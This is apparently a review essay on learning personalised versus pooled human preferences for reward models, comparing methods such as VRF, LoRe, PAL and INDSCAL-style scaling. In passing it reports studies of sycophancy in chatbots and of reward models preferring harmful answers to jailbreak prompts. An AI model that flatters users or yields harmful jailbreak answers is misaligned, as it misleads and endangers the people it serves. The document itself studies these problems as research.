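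An encoder network maps each of the person's past comparisons to a position and a variance. VRF then combines these, giving more influence to positions with lower variance. On one dimension, a position of 2 with variance 1 and a position of 5 with variance 2 combine to (2 × 1 + 5 × ½) / 1.5 = 3, with a variance of 0.67. The combined position and variance define a bell curve for the person. Each basis function has its own bell curve in the same space, and gets a larger weight the closer its curve is to the person's. Because the encoder is trained on the whole population, it needs no further optimisation for a newcomer. Computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for the methods that have to fit them.

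VRF also changes the Bradley–Terry loss. It divides the expected lead μ by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² measures how much the basis functions disagree about the pair, given the person's weights. Suppose someone has weights of ½ on two functions, one of which puts A ahead by 3 and the other B ahead by 1. The expected lead is 1 and σ² is 4, so the lead shrinks to 0.62 and A's chance of winning falls from 73% to 65%. If the weights are even because there is little data about this person, the correction makes sense. But it applies equally to someone who is known to care equally about two things that favor different options, and in that case it is right only if the conflict also makes people's choices less consistent.

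Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM datasets. In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score every response, and each simulated user is a weighted mixture of the ten. In TL;DR, paid workers choose between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows held-out accuracy, averaged over five runs and over people inside and outside the training data.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per person | PRISM |
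|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model for all | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

VRF's large gain is on PersonalLLM, which was built with shared features and personal weights. This gain shows that VRF can recover that structure when it exists. On real people's judgments, VRF leads a single reward model by about 2 points. On PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% for the people it had trained on but 81.1% for new people, well below the single model.

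Badly estimated personal weights can be worse than none. When Lee and colleagues restored the ordinary loss in VRF, its accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below that of the model that ignores who is choosing. The full version's probabilities were also better calibrated, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on PRISM falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

### Ideal points

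In a weighted sum, more of a feature is either always better or always worse for a given person, which describes many tastes poorly. Someone who likes three-paragraph answers may find one paragraph too short and five too long.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for such cases in 1950. Everybody shares one space, and each person has an *ideal point* in it and prefers options closer to that point. If Gus's ideal length is 3 paragraphs and the score is minus the squared distance, answers of 1, 3 and 5 paragraphs score −4, 0 and −4, and no single weight on length can rank the 3-paragraph answer first.

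The two models are closer than they look, though. With a for the ideal point and x for the option, the score is

−(x − a)² = 2a · x − x² − a²

and the last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in any comparison. What remains is a weighted sum of two features, length and squared length. The weight on length is personal (2a, so 6 for Gus), and the weight on squared length is −1 for everyone. Canal and colleagues use this rearrangement to make their estimation problem linear. An ideal-point model therefore still has shared features, but it pools one of the weights.

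PAL puts ideal points on top of a language model. In PAL-A, a shared network maps responses into a space where distance is meant to match people's sense of similarity. Each person's ideal point is a mixture of a few prototype points, so only the mixing proportions have to be learned for a new person. PAL-B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with the angle between the ideal point and the response. Bose and colleagues note that this makes PAL-B a special case of LoRe's weighted sum.

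Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a variant of the Reddit summaries in which summary length determines the labels: most people prefer long summaries and the rest prefer short ones. With two prototypes, PAL-B predicted 92.8% of choices for people in the training data and 91.6% for newcomers who had each supplied ten answers. An earlier personalised method predicted 91% for the first group but only 55% for newcomers. It would be hard to design a more favourable test, since it involves only one feature and two kinds of people.

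With the workers' real choices, the advantage disappeared. In a 2024 version of *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues got 59.3% with one prototype for everybody, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They blame the data. Developers often give annotators a strict rubric and keep those who agree with the researchers, which, they argue, collects the rubric's criteria instead of people's preferences. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, more than one person labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and they disagreed on only 701. This is a fair defence of personal weights, which can't improve predictions where nobody disagrees, but it also means that such datasets can't provide evidence for them.

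### How many comparisons each person has to answer

The mathematical case is stronger because we can calculate exactly what sharing saves. Canal and colleagues study ideal points in a space of d features where the right measure of distance, the *metric*, is unknown. The metric has one number for each feature and one for each pair, or d(d + 1)/2 in all, while each ideal point has d numbers.

With ten features, the metric has 55 numbers and each person's ideal point has ten. The counts here assume that people can report exactly how much closer one option is than the other. One person alone would have to answer at least 65 questions. If 55 people share the metric, 11 questions each can be enough, with ten used to locate the person's own ideal point and one to help learn the common metric. The questions must be well chosen and cover at least 66 different items, because sharing the metric does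 not reduce the number of items needed.

Real answers give only the winning option and are sometimes wrong, so learning from them takes more comparisons. The number per person still grows in proportion to d when enough people share a metric, and to d² when each person has their own. If only r directions in the space matter, it grows in proportion to r.

Canal and colleagues also tried this on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, described by lightness and two colour axes. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, a common metric predicted new choices slightly better than 48 private ones. With many more, the private metrics did better. Sharing helped because data were scarce, and the people do not seem to have had exactly the same metric. The standard distance between colours, which is designed to match how different they look, predicted choices markedly worse than the learned metric,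 in which lightness dominates. A measure of how similar things look to people may therefore be a poor measure of what they care about.

Weighted sums have a similar theory. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that a pretrained model describes each response by d numbers, that a shared function reduces these to k features, and that each of N people has k weights and answers n comparisons. Leaving out constants, their bound on how far a personalised system falls short of the best one is

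√( k · C / (N · n) + (k + log N) / n )

where C measures how many different reward functions the model could represent. The first term is the price of learning the features, and it is divided by all N · n comparisons because everybody contributes. The second is the price of one person's weights, and only that person's n answers reduce it.

If the shared function is linear, C is roughly k(d + N), whereas giving each person their own d weights would make it Nd. With 4,096 numbers per response (d), 1,000 people (N) and eight features (k), that is about 41,000 compared with 4.1 million. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can get the shortfall below the order of √(k/n). The features can be learned from other people's data, but each person still has to answer enough questions to estimate their own k weights.

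Both results take the shared features as given. Park and colleagues also assume that people's weights are diverse enough to cover all k directions evenly. If everyone in the training data weighed honesty against harm in the same proportion, their choices would reveal only that mixture, leaving no basis for predicting the choices of a newcomer with other priorities. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) offers guarantees under a looser condition. It imposes a low-rank structure on the parameters of all the personal reward models together, without requiring everyone to share one representation.

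### Where the parallel with INDSCAL holds

INDSCAL needed diversity too, since Dana's judgments could fix the axes only in combination with Eli's. In both kinds of model, a newcomer's weights can also be estimated by regression once the common part is known. The two kinds differ first in the question people answer.

| | INDSCAL | LoRe and PReF | PAL-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How alike are A and B? | Which is better? | Which is better? |
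| Shared | Positions of the options | Reward basis | Map of responses and prototype points |
| Personal | How far each dimension stretches | Weight on each basis function | Location of the ideal point |
| More of a feature is | Neither good nor bad | Always good or always bad | Good up to a point |

INDSCAL weights have no direction, so one would still have to ask which end of each dimension a person prefers before using the weights in an objective.

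The shape of the data also affects whether personal weights fix the axes. INDSCAL has a full options-by-options table for each person, and the shared positions enter every cell twice. PReF has one row per person, and the basis enters each cell once, so the personal weights do not fix its axes as they do INDSCAL's.

Ideal-point models reverse what INDSCAL treats as shared and personal. In Canal's model, all 48 people stretch the colour space in the same way but have different favourite colours, whereas INDSCAL lets the stretching vary between people and has no favourites. Giving each person their own metric worked better once there were plenty of answers. This version corresponds to IDIOSCAL, because a full metric allows rotation as well as stretching.

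*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as "estimating user-specific weights over a shared preference basis" and learns that basis from anonymous choices in simulated driving and robot tasks. The researchers subtract the features of each rejected option from those of the chosen one and use the directions in which these differences vary most as the basis. A newcomer's answers then determine their weights, which are larger for directions that better predict those answers. This protects privacy and makes more data usable. But the differences can vary because the options varied, even if everybody wanted the same thing. Anonymous data also never contain the information about who differed from whom, which Horan's averaging lost.

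## The case for one pooled objective

Pooling the weights as well as the features means newcomers don't have to answer any questions. This is standard practice, but few researchers defend it outright. Most arguments for it come from people who defend one part of it, or from opponents who state the arguments in order to rebut them.

### Why estimate everything once

The simplest argument for pooling is that one person usually supplies too little data. Suppose someone prefers the franker of two responses about half the time. An estimate of that rate from ten of their answers will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Ten answers each from a thousand people give the crowd's rate to within about a point. The crowd's rate is therefore the better guess about anyone who differs from the crowd by less than 16 points. Even adding only a few weights for each person may not improve accuracy.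 LoRe does this, and it was no more accurate than a single model on PRISM.

Pooling also makes more sense if annotators are applying a common standard than if they are expressing their own tastes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take the first view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises their argument, annotators judge responses against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which are norms for the role of an assistant, rather than reporting what they want, all things considered. If so, two annotators who disagree are like two examiners who give an essay different marks, and averaging the marks is reasonable.

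However, this argument supports having one standard per system, not necessarily finding it by averaging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise naive aggregation of preferences and want AI systems to follow norms that people have agreed on for each system. A pooled reward model reflects such norms only if its annotators worked from them.

A single objective is also easier to check, because an auditor can test it on a set of dangerous prompts. With personal weights, the auditor would have to cover the whole range of weights that users might have. Giving everyone different answers may also harm public debate. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalised content can create echo chambers and fragment public discourse.

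The last argument for pooling is that it may reduce flattery. People like to be agreed with, so a model fitted to one user's choices may learn to agree with that user. A pooled fit also includes choices by people who don't share the user's mistakes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to endorse a claim it should question or correct. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also raised it, so a match with the user doesn't fully explain the increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in GPT 5.1. Both studies put information about the user into the prompt rather than fitting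 a reward model to one person, so they support the argument only indirectly.

Pooled data can reward flattery too. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of responses, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable response won 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one won 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable response won slightly more often for such claims, by 2.3 points. The researchers suggest that Arena voters may pick what they personally like, while the other annotators may judge with values in mind. What annotators think they are judging may therefore matter as much as whether developers pool the results. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that three public reward models of very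 different sizes favour agreement on a similar share of prompts.

### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a pooled fit computes when people differ in ways the data do not record. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They showed that the fit still ranks options by *Borda count*, the probability that people pick an option over another, averaged over the other options.

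The proof is short. Raising an option's score raises the model's prediction of how often it wins. If the option really wins more often than predicted, a higher score reduces the loss, and if it wins less often, a lower score does. Training therefore settles where the two rates are equal:

average of P(A over B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Both averages are over the options B that A is compared with. The left side is A's Borda count, and the right side rises with r(A), so a higher count requires a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

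A Borda count records how often people prefer an option, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 points, the other 40% prefer B to A by 1.0, and everyone always picks what they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, which matches neither group's preference. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 points.

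Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on the users' choices would mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few who need them.

The reversal depends on people choosing without error. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the 60% who prefer A pick it only 52% of the time, because their preference is weak, and the other 40% pick it 27% of the time. A then wins 42% of comparisons overall, and the pooled fit correctly puts B ahead. Inconsistent choices show that a preference is weak, but this information fades as choices become more consistent. If we multiply every lead by 20, A wins 53% of comparisons and the pooled fit puts it ahead again.

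Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a condition under which pooling does rank options by average utility. Roughly, the hidden differences between people must spread every option's scores in the same way, and independently for each option. Pell Grants break this condition because people differ far more about them than about other content. The researchers also proved that any method that uses only such anonymous comparisons will get the order of average utilities wrong for some population.

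### What later work has added

A Borda count also depends on which other options are available. The earlier example of people who choose without error could include a response C, a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

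B now beats A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The 60% could make A win again by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 40% and raise C's to 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport this way.

Paraphrases are a practical problem because language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting is sensitive to near-copies, and a repair that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones. They also note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before fitting. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it would come first again.

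A reward model that adds up weighted features can score one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. This cannot happen when each response's score can be set independently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. The combined model had no information about which standard each annotator had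 used, so it could not learn that safety should take priority on these prompts.

### When the average fits nobody

Psychologists ran into a similar problem when they averaged judgments of similarity. Suppose Hal, Ida and Jon judge the distances between three options:

| Person | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ida | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Jon | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

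Nobody can draw Hal's distances on a map, because going from A to C through B would be shorter than going straight there. Nobody can draw Ida's or Jon's either, for the same reason, but the average of their distances and Hal's forms an equilateral triangle.

Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994) showed in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* that scaling models often fit averaged judgments very well even when they fit no individual's judgments. They suspect that averaging makes data more symmetrical. For example, if one person finds A more like B than B is like A, and another finds the reverse, the two asymmetries cancel. They also simulated noisy judgments using one rule for measuring distance and found that a different rule could fit the averages better. A good fit to pooled data is therefore poor evidence about how any individual thinks.

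Choices can mislead in the same way. *The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects* looks at how adding a third option changes people's choice between two others. It repeated two experiments on three such effects and found that people generally did not show all three. Different people showed different effects, and many had a bias towards one dimension of the options, which was much larger than any of the effects.

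Researchers can partly guard against this. *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling* proposes a Bayesian measure that accounts for how precise the averaged data are. In simulations, the measure rejected the averaged map when a significant proportion of people used different maps.

Averaging may still be the only option. In *Food, mammals, & countries*, a dataset of similarity ratings, each participant rated 158 of the 3,160 pairs in one domain. The researchers call pooling "practically unavoidable" with so many pairs. The pooled ratings were very stable, with reliabilities of 0.87 for countries, 0.94 for foods and 0.97 for mammals. This stability shows only that another crowd would produce much the same average. Individuals' ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.54 for countries, 0.69 for foods and 0.77 for mammals. These correlations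 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone whose correlation with the group was below 0.25, including 98 people who rated countries.

### Majority labels on hateful posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studis pooling by majority vote in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the 950 test posts where they disagreed, they were split only between hate speech and offensive.

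The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. One learned the majority labels, another learned the proportion of votes for each label, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

| Trained on | Accuracy where annotators agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence in errors on hate/offensive splits |
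|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Proportions of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The model trained on majority labels was 22 points less accurate on contested posts, and its wrong predictions were much too confident. Some drop is unsurprising, because the majority on a contested post may be only two people out of three. Keeping the annotators separate made the model less overconfident but also less accurate on these posts. This is a weak test of personal models, though, because averaging the outputs pools the annotators again at the last step.

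Three annotators per post are too few to distinguish a real difference in standards from a mistake, since a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the post. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and these highlights provide some evidence against carelessness. In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed about hate speech versus offensiveness, the words that both had highlighted made up at least half of all the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. They seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between hate speech and offensiveness in different places, though three labels per post aren't enough to establish why.

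### How defenders of pooling can reply

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that pooling serves an "average user" who does not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want caveats, the model will be direct with everyone. With three independent style questions that each divide people 60 to 40, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

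Defenders can concede this point about style and still object to using average utility instead. Average utility gives more influence to people with stronger preferences, which helps the students who need Pell Grants but would also help fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable, which is a reasonable aim for a system that millions share, even if the answers are sometimes bland.

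Pooling doesn't have to hide disagreement either. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method fits one model for everybody but estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A developer can then rank responses by the low end of the range, which penalises those that do badly by somebody's standard. On the mixed HH-RLHF data, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the model preferred the harmful answer from 25.1% with the ordinary combined model to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs no record of who made each choice or which standard they used.

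Some advocates of personalisation would keep part of the objective shared. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose that national or international rules, and then each organisation's rules, should limit how far users can adapt a model. Gârbacea also wants universal safety constraints, within which personal preferences can vary. Somebody still has to set those limits for everyone, including people who, like HateXplain's annotators, disagree about what counts as harmful.

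## The case for personal features

A safety limit that applies to everyone depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by harm. If they don't, a shared feature called "harm" is wrong for some people, and so are any weights a developer estimates for it. Supporters of personal features conclude that, before estimating weights or combining anything, developers should learn what each person or group of similar people notices.

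### Points-of-view analysis

Psychologists had a method for this before INDSCAL. In *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling*, Tucker and Messick (1963) objected to both of the usual ways of drawing maps from judgments of similarity. A map of the "average person" may describe nobody, and a separate map for each person takes many judgments and is hard to compare. Researchers had found only subtle differences between the average maps of different groups. Tucker and Messick pointed out that people might really see things alike, or that researchers might have grouped them by the wrong characteristics and averaged the differences away.

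Their points-of-view analysis instead looks for types of judge in the judgments themselves:

1. Make one table with a row for each pair of options and a column for each person.
2. Find a few sets of distances, the viewpoints, whose weighted sums come as close as possible to everybody's column.
3. If one viewpoint is enough, use a single map. If not, rotate the viewpoints, for instance so that each person depends mainly on one of them.
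4. Draw a separate map for each viewpoint.

Suppose one viewpoint has distances of 1 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 4 between B and C, and another has 4, 4 and 1 for the same pairs. Someone who scores ½ on both has distances of 2.5, 4 and 2.5. Each score weights a whole set of distances rather than a single dimension, so the maps need not share any dimensions. A researcher can check whether people's scores correlate with their personality or politics.

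Ross objected to the method in 1966 because scores could be negative (Meulman and Verboon, 1993, *Points of View Analysis Revisited*). In the example, someone with scores of 1 and −½ would have a distance of −1 between A and B, which no map can show. Carroll and Chang, quoted in Heiser's Psychometric Society commentary, thought the method "little more powerful than doing separate scalings" and added that it would be very surprising if people's maps had nothing in common. Bloxom (1968) had already proposed a single space with personal weights, as a refinement of Tucker and Messick's model, in *Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling*. After 1970, INDSCAL largely replaced points-of-view analysis.

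Carroll and Chang were probably right that people's maps have something in common, but INDSCAL makes the much stronger assumption that the maps share every dimension.

### Two maps of the Dutch parliament

Meulman and Verboon revived the method to study groups. Their version assigns each person to exactly one viewpoint, fits all the maps at once and rules out negative weights. They also showed that this version is a special case of INDSCAL. For example, two viewpoints with two dimensions each make up one four-dimensional space, in which each person has zero weight on the other group's two dimensions.

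One can therefore always describe personal features as shared ones by putting everybody's features into one large space and setting most of the weights to zero. The two descriptions differ in the number of dimensions and in how much one person's judgments help to estimate another's map.

Meulman and Verboon's main example uses a 1979–1980 survey in which 139 of the 150 members of the Dutch Second Chamber rated their sympathy for 14 parties from 0 to 100. They rescaled each member's ratings and treated the differences between them as distances between the parties. The analysis put 64 members, nearly all from left-wing and progressive parties, into one group, and 75 members, mostly Christian Democrats and conservatives, into the other. The Christian Democrats are near the far-right Farmers' Party on the left-wing group's map but far from it on the centre-right group's map. Across all pairs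 of parties, the correlation between the two maps' distances is just 0.042.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Two viewpoints, two dimensions each | 195 | 0.183 |
| INDSCAL, two dimensions | 306 | 0.182 |
| INDSCAL, three dimensions | 459 | 0.158 |

The two viewpoints fit the ratings as well as a two-dimensional INDSCAL space did, and used about a third fewer numbers. They were also more stable when Meulman and Verboon repeated the analysis on random resamples of the members. The comparison somewhat favours the viewpoints, because the INDSCAL runs used ratings already rescaled to fit the viewpoints.

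It is less clear that the two groups saw the parties differently. Two members could agree that three parties stand at 3, 5 and 7 on a left–right line, and both like a party less the further it is from their own position. A member at 3 would like the first party much more than the third, while a member at 5 would like those two equally, so the method would put those two parties at the same point. Different ideal points on a shared map can therefore produce different viewpoints.

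Conversely, two people can share a viewpoint and want opposite things. One member of the conservative-liberal VVD ended up in the left-wing group after ranking the parties in almost exactly the opposite order to the average social democrat.

### The size–weight illusion

People may also use the same basic dimensions but combine them differently. A small object feels heavier than a large one of the same mass, and the strength of this illusion may vary from person to person. Dunn and Harshman (1982), in *A Multidimensional Scaling Model for the Size-Weight Illusion*, describe it with one angle θ for each person:

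heavinessᵢ = cos θᵢ · mass − sin θᵢ · size

Here mass means how heavy the object would feel without the illusion. At an angle of zero, size has no effect. At 16.2 degrees, heaviness is 0.96 × mass − 0.28 × size, so each extra unit of size reduces heaviness by 0.28 units.

INDSCAL can stretch a heaviness axis for one person and shrink it for another, but the axis must be the same mixture of mass and size for everyone. IDIOSCAL allows each person a different mixture but leaves the axes undetermined. Dunn and Harshman solved this by using a theory of the size-weight illusion to fix the axes, so that only the angle and the weights varied from person to person.

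Nineteen people lifted pairs of black plastic blocks, one in each hand, and rated how different the two were from 0 to 9. The nine blocks came in three sizes and three masses. In the first experiment, participants had to pay equal attention to size and heaviness. In the second, some had to pay more attention to size and others to heaviness. These instructions changed the weights people gave size and heaviness considerably, but changed the angle only a little.

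The angles were almost the same for everyone. In the first experiment, excluding one unusual participant, they varied by only about 1.5 degrees either way. INDSCAL's predictions had a correlation of 0.965 with the ratings, slightly above the special model's 0.956, though INDSCAL used more parameters. Fixed axes were too restrictive in principle but did not noticeably worsen the fit here. Fitting INDSCAL alone could not have shown this, because it cannot represent differences in the illusion.

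Harshman had found much wider variation in an unpublished study in 1973. His participants lifted the blocks one after the other and compared them from memory, and he drew a separate map for each person. Dunn and Harshman acknowledge that their model, which forces size and heaviness into right angles for everybody, may have hidden some of the variation.

This kind of difference matters less in a reward model than in a model of distances. Someone who wants the block that feels lightest has a weight of −1 on their own heaviness feature. Weights of −0.96 on mass and 0.28 on size give each block the same score as that personal feature does. Shared features can therefore predict this person's choices, although a reader of the weights could wrongly conclude that the person likes large blocks.

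### When more data does not help

Bobu and colleagues propose a measure that explains when shared features are good enough. They wrote it for a robot learning from one person, but it also works if the robot's features are the ones a developer has pooled:

alignment = −min over F of Σₛ ‖F · φ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ · (number of robot features)

φ_R(s) and φ_H(s) are the robot's and the person's lists of feature values in situation s. F is a single linear transformation, which may stretch and mix the robot's features but has to be the same in every situation. The first part of the formula measures how closely the best F can reproduce the person's features. The second penalises the robot for having many features, since irrelevant ones may lead it to learn accidental patterns.

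Personal heaviness does well on this measure because it is a fixed mixture of mass and size. Problems arise if Cem sees extra harm in only some responses. Suppose the shared features give every frank answer an honesty of 1 and a harm of 1, but Cem sees a harm of 3 in the frank medical answers. With weights of 2 on honesty and −1 on harm, he scores the medical answers −1 and the other frank answers 1. Against an evasive answer that scores 0, he picks the frank medical answer 27% of the time and the other frank answers 73% of the time.

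A model with only the shared features has to give both kinds of answer the same score. If half of Cem's comparisons are medical, the best it can do is predict 50% for both. A million more comparisons would only bring its predictions closer to 50%, so Cem needs another feature.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study the same problem through similarity. A learner told that stealing candy is wrong will apply this to whatever it treats as similar. Wynn and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that errors grow as the learner's similarity judgments diverge from the teacher's. Misjudging how new cases resemble familiar ones matters more than misjudging how familiar cases resemble each other.

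They then had AI agents choose repeatedly between described actions and learn from human value judgments. Each agent had a fixed set of similarities, taken from people or from a language model. Agents with more human-like similarities learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. If people's own similarities differ enough, the same argument applies to a learner that uses the crowd's similarities to learn one person's values.

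### Inferring concepts and values together

Neither result shows how to find out what a person notices. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) try to infer both what a person notices and what they want from their behaviour. Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she likes it better.

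The usual method for learning from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, asks which rewards R would make a person's actions likely, assuming that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues add the person's simplified picture, or *construal*, as a second unknown:

P(R, construal | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, construal) · P(R, construal)

Suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach both the bakery and the fast-food place, she has a 90% chance of picking the one she prefers. On two of three trips, the bakery is in the closed courtyard and she goes for fast food. On the third, it is on an open street and she goes there. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building calculates the probability of these choices as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if she prefers fast food. If the two preferences were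 equally likely at the start, the observer concludes that there is a 10% chance she prefers the bakery.

Another observer thinks there is a 50% chance that she didn't know. If she didn't, the first two trips reveal nothing about her preference, because she had no choice. The likelihoods become ½ × 0.009 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.4545 and ½ × 0.081 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.0905, and the chance that she prefers the bakery rises to 83%.

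Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward an AI system can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to the largest possible reward, to the gap between the real world and the person's picture of it, and to γ/(1 − γ)². Here γ is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit is much higher in tasks that need long-term planning.

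In one experiment, 100 people watched replays of walkers moving through mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had passable notches that a walker might overlook. Participants judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hardest case, the walker went to the yellow goal in two of three mazes, but only because the pink one seemed out of reach. Even so, 70% of participants inferred that the walker preferred pink, and at least 98% were right in each of the other three cases. The joint model, which inferred both preferences and construals (how each walker pictured the maze), also got the hard case right. The model that ignored construals gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

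The joint model's answers had a correlation of 0.970 with people's, compared with 0.757 for the simpler model, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook notches and would always choose their favourite goal if it seemed accessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

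The model's task is also easy, since it has to account for only one thing that a walker might miss. Rane and colleagues admit that real situations have countless more features, and their hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient for them.

### Asking people what a value means

Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 people at the University of Waterloo define "respectful" behaviour for an agent on a six-by-six grid. The grid had four orchards, each belonging to one agent, with apples and garbage scattered about. Participants judged whether the blue agent was respectful while it picked apples.

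*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a program that grouped recorded episodes by similarity and showed each participant a typical one from each group. The participant explained in a few sentences whether the agent had been respectful. A language model then guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others. In one example, it guessed that staying in one's own orchard mattered, and suggested picking up garbage and stealing apples as other possible features. After the participant replied, the program asked about an episode on which the model's judgment was uncertain. A language model then used the whole conversation to judge new episodes, so the participant's own definition replaced a fitted list of weights.

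Afterwards, all the participants labelled the same 50 episodes. The researchers found 12 features in the conversations. One participant used a single feature and three used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. On average, two participants shared about 36% of the features that either of them used.

| Method | Examples per person | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 | 68% |
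| Language model with explained examples only | 4 | 59% |
| Separate small neural network for each person | 30 | 59% |
| One small neural network for everybody | 30 | 48% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing gives 50%. The pooled network did no better than guessing, even though it had 21 times as much data as each personal network. Blair and colleagues take the results as evidence that people interpret respect in fundamentally different ways.

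I would expect a fairer test to include shared features with personal weights, which the researchers did not try.

That model could use all 12 features for everyone, with a weight of zero on the ones a person ignores. It would still represent some definitions poorly, because most participants combined features through conditional rules. A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "entering another orchard is fine if the agent is collecting garbage" unless the combination is itself a feature.

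The count of features is also uncertain, since people may use features they never mention. Several participants revised their definitions after reading the model's suggestions, which may have helped them think or may have introduced ideas that weren't their own.

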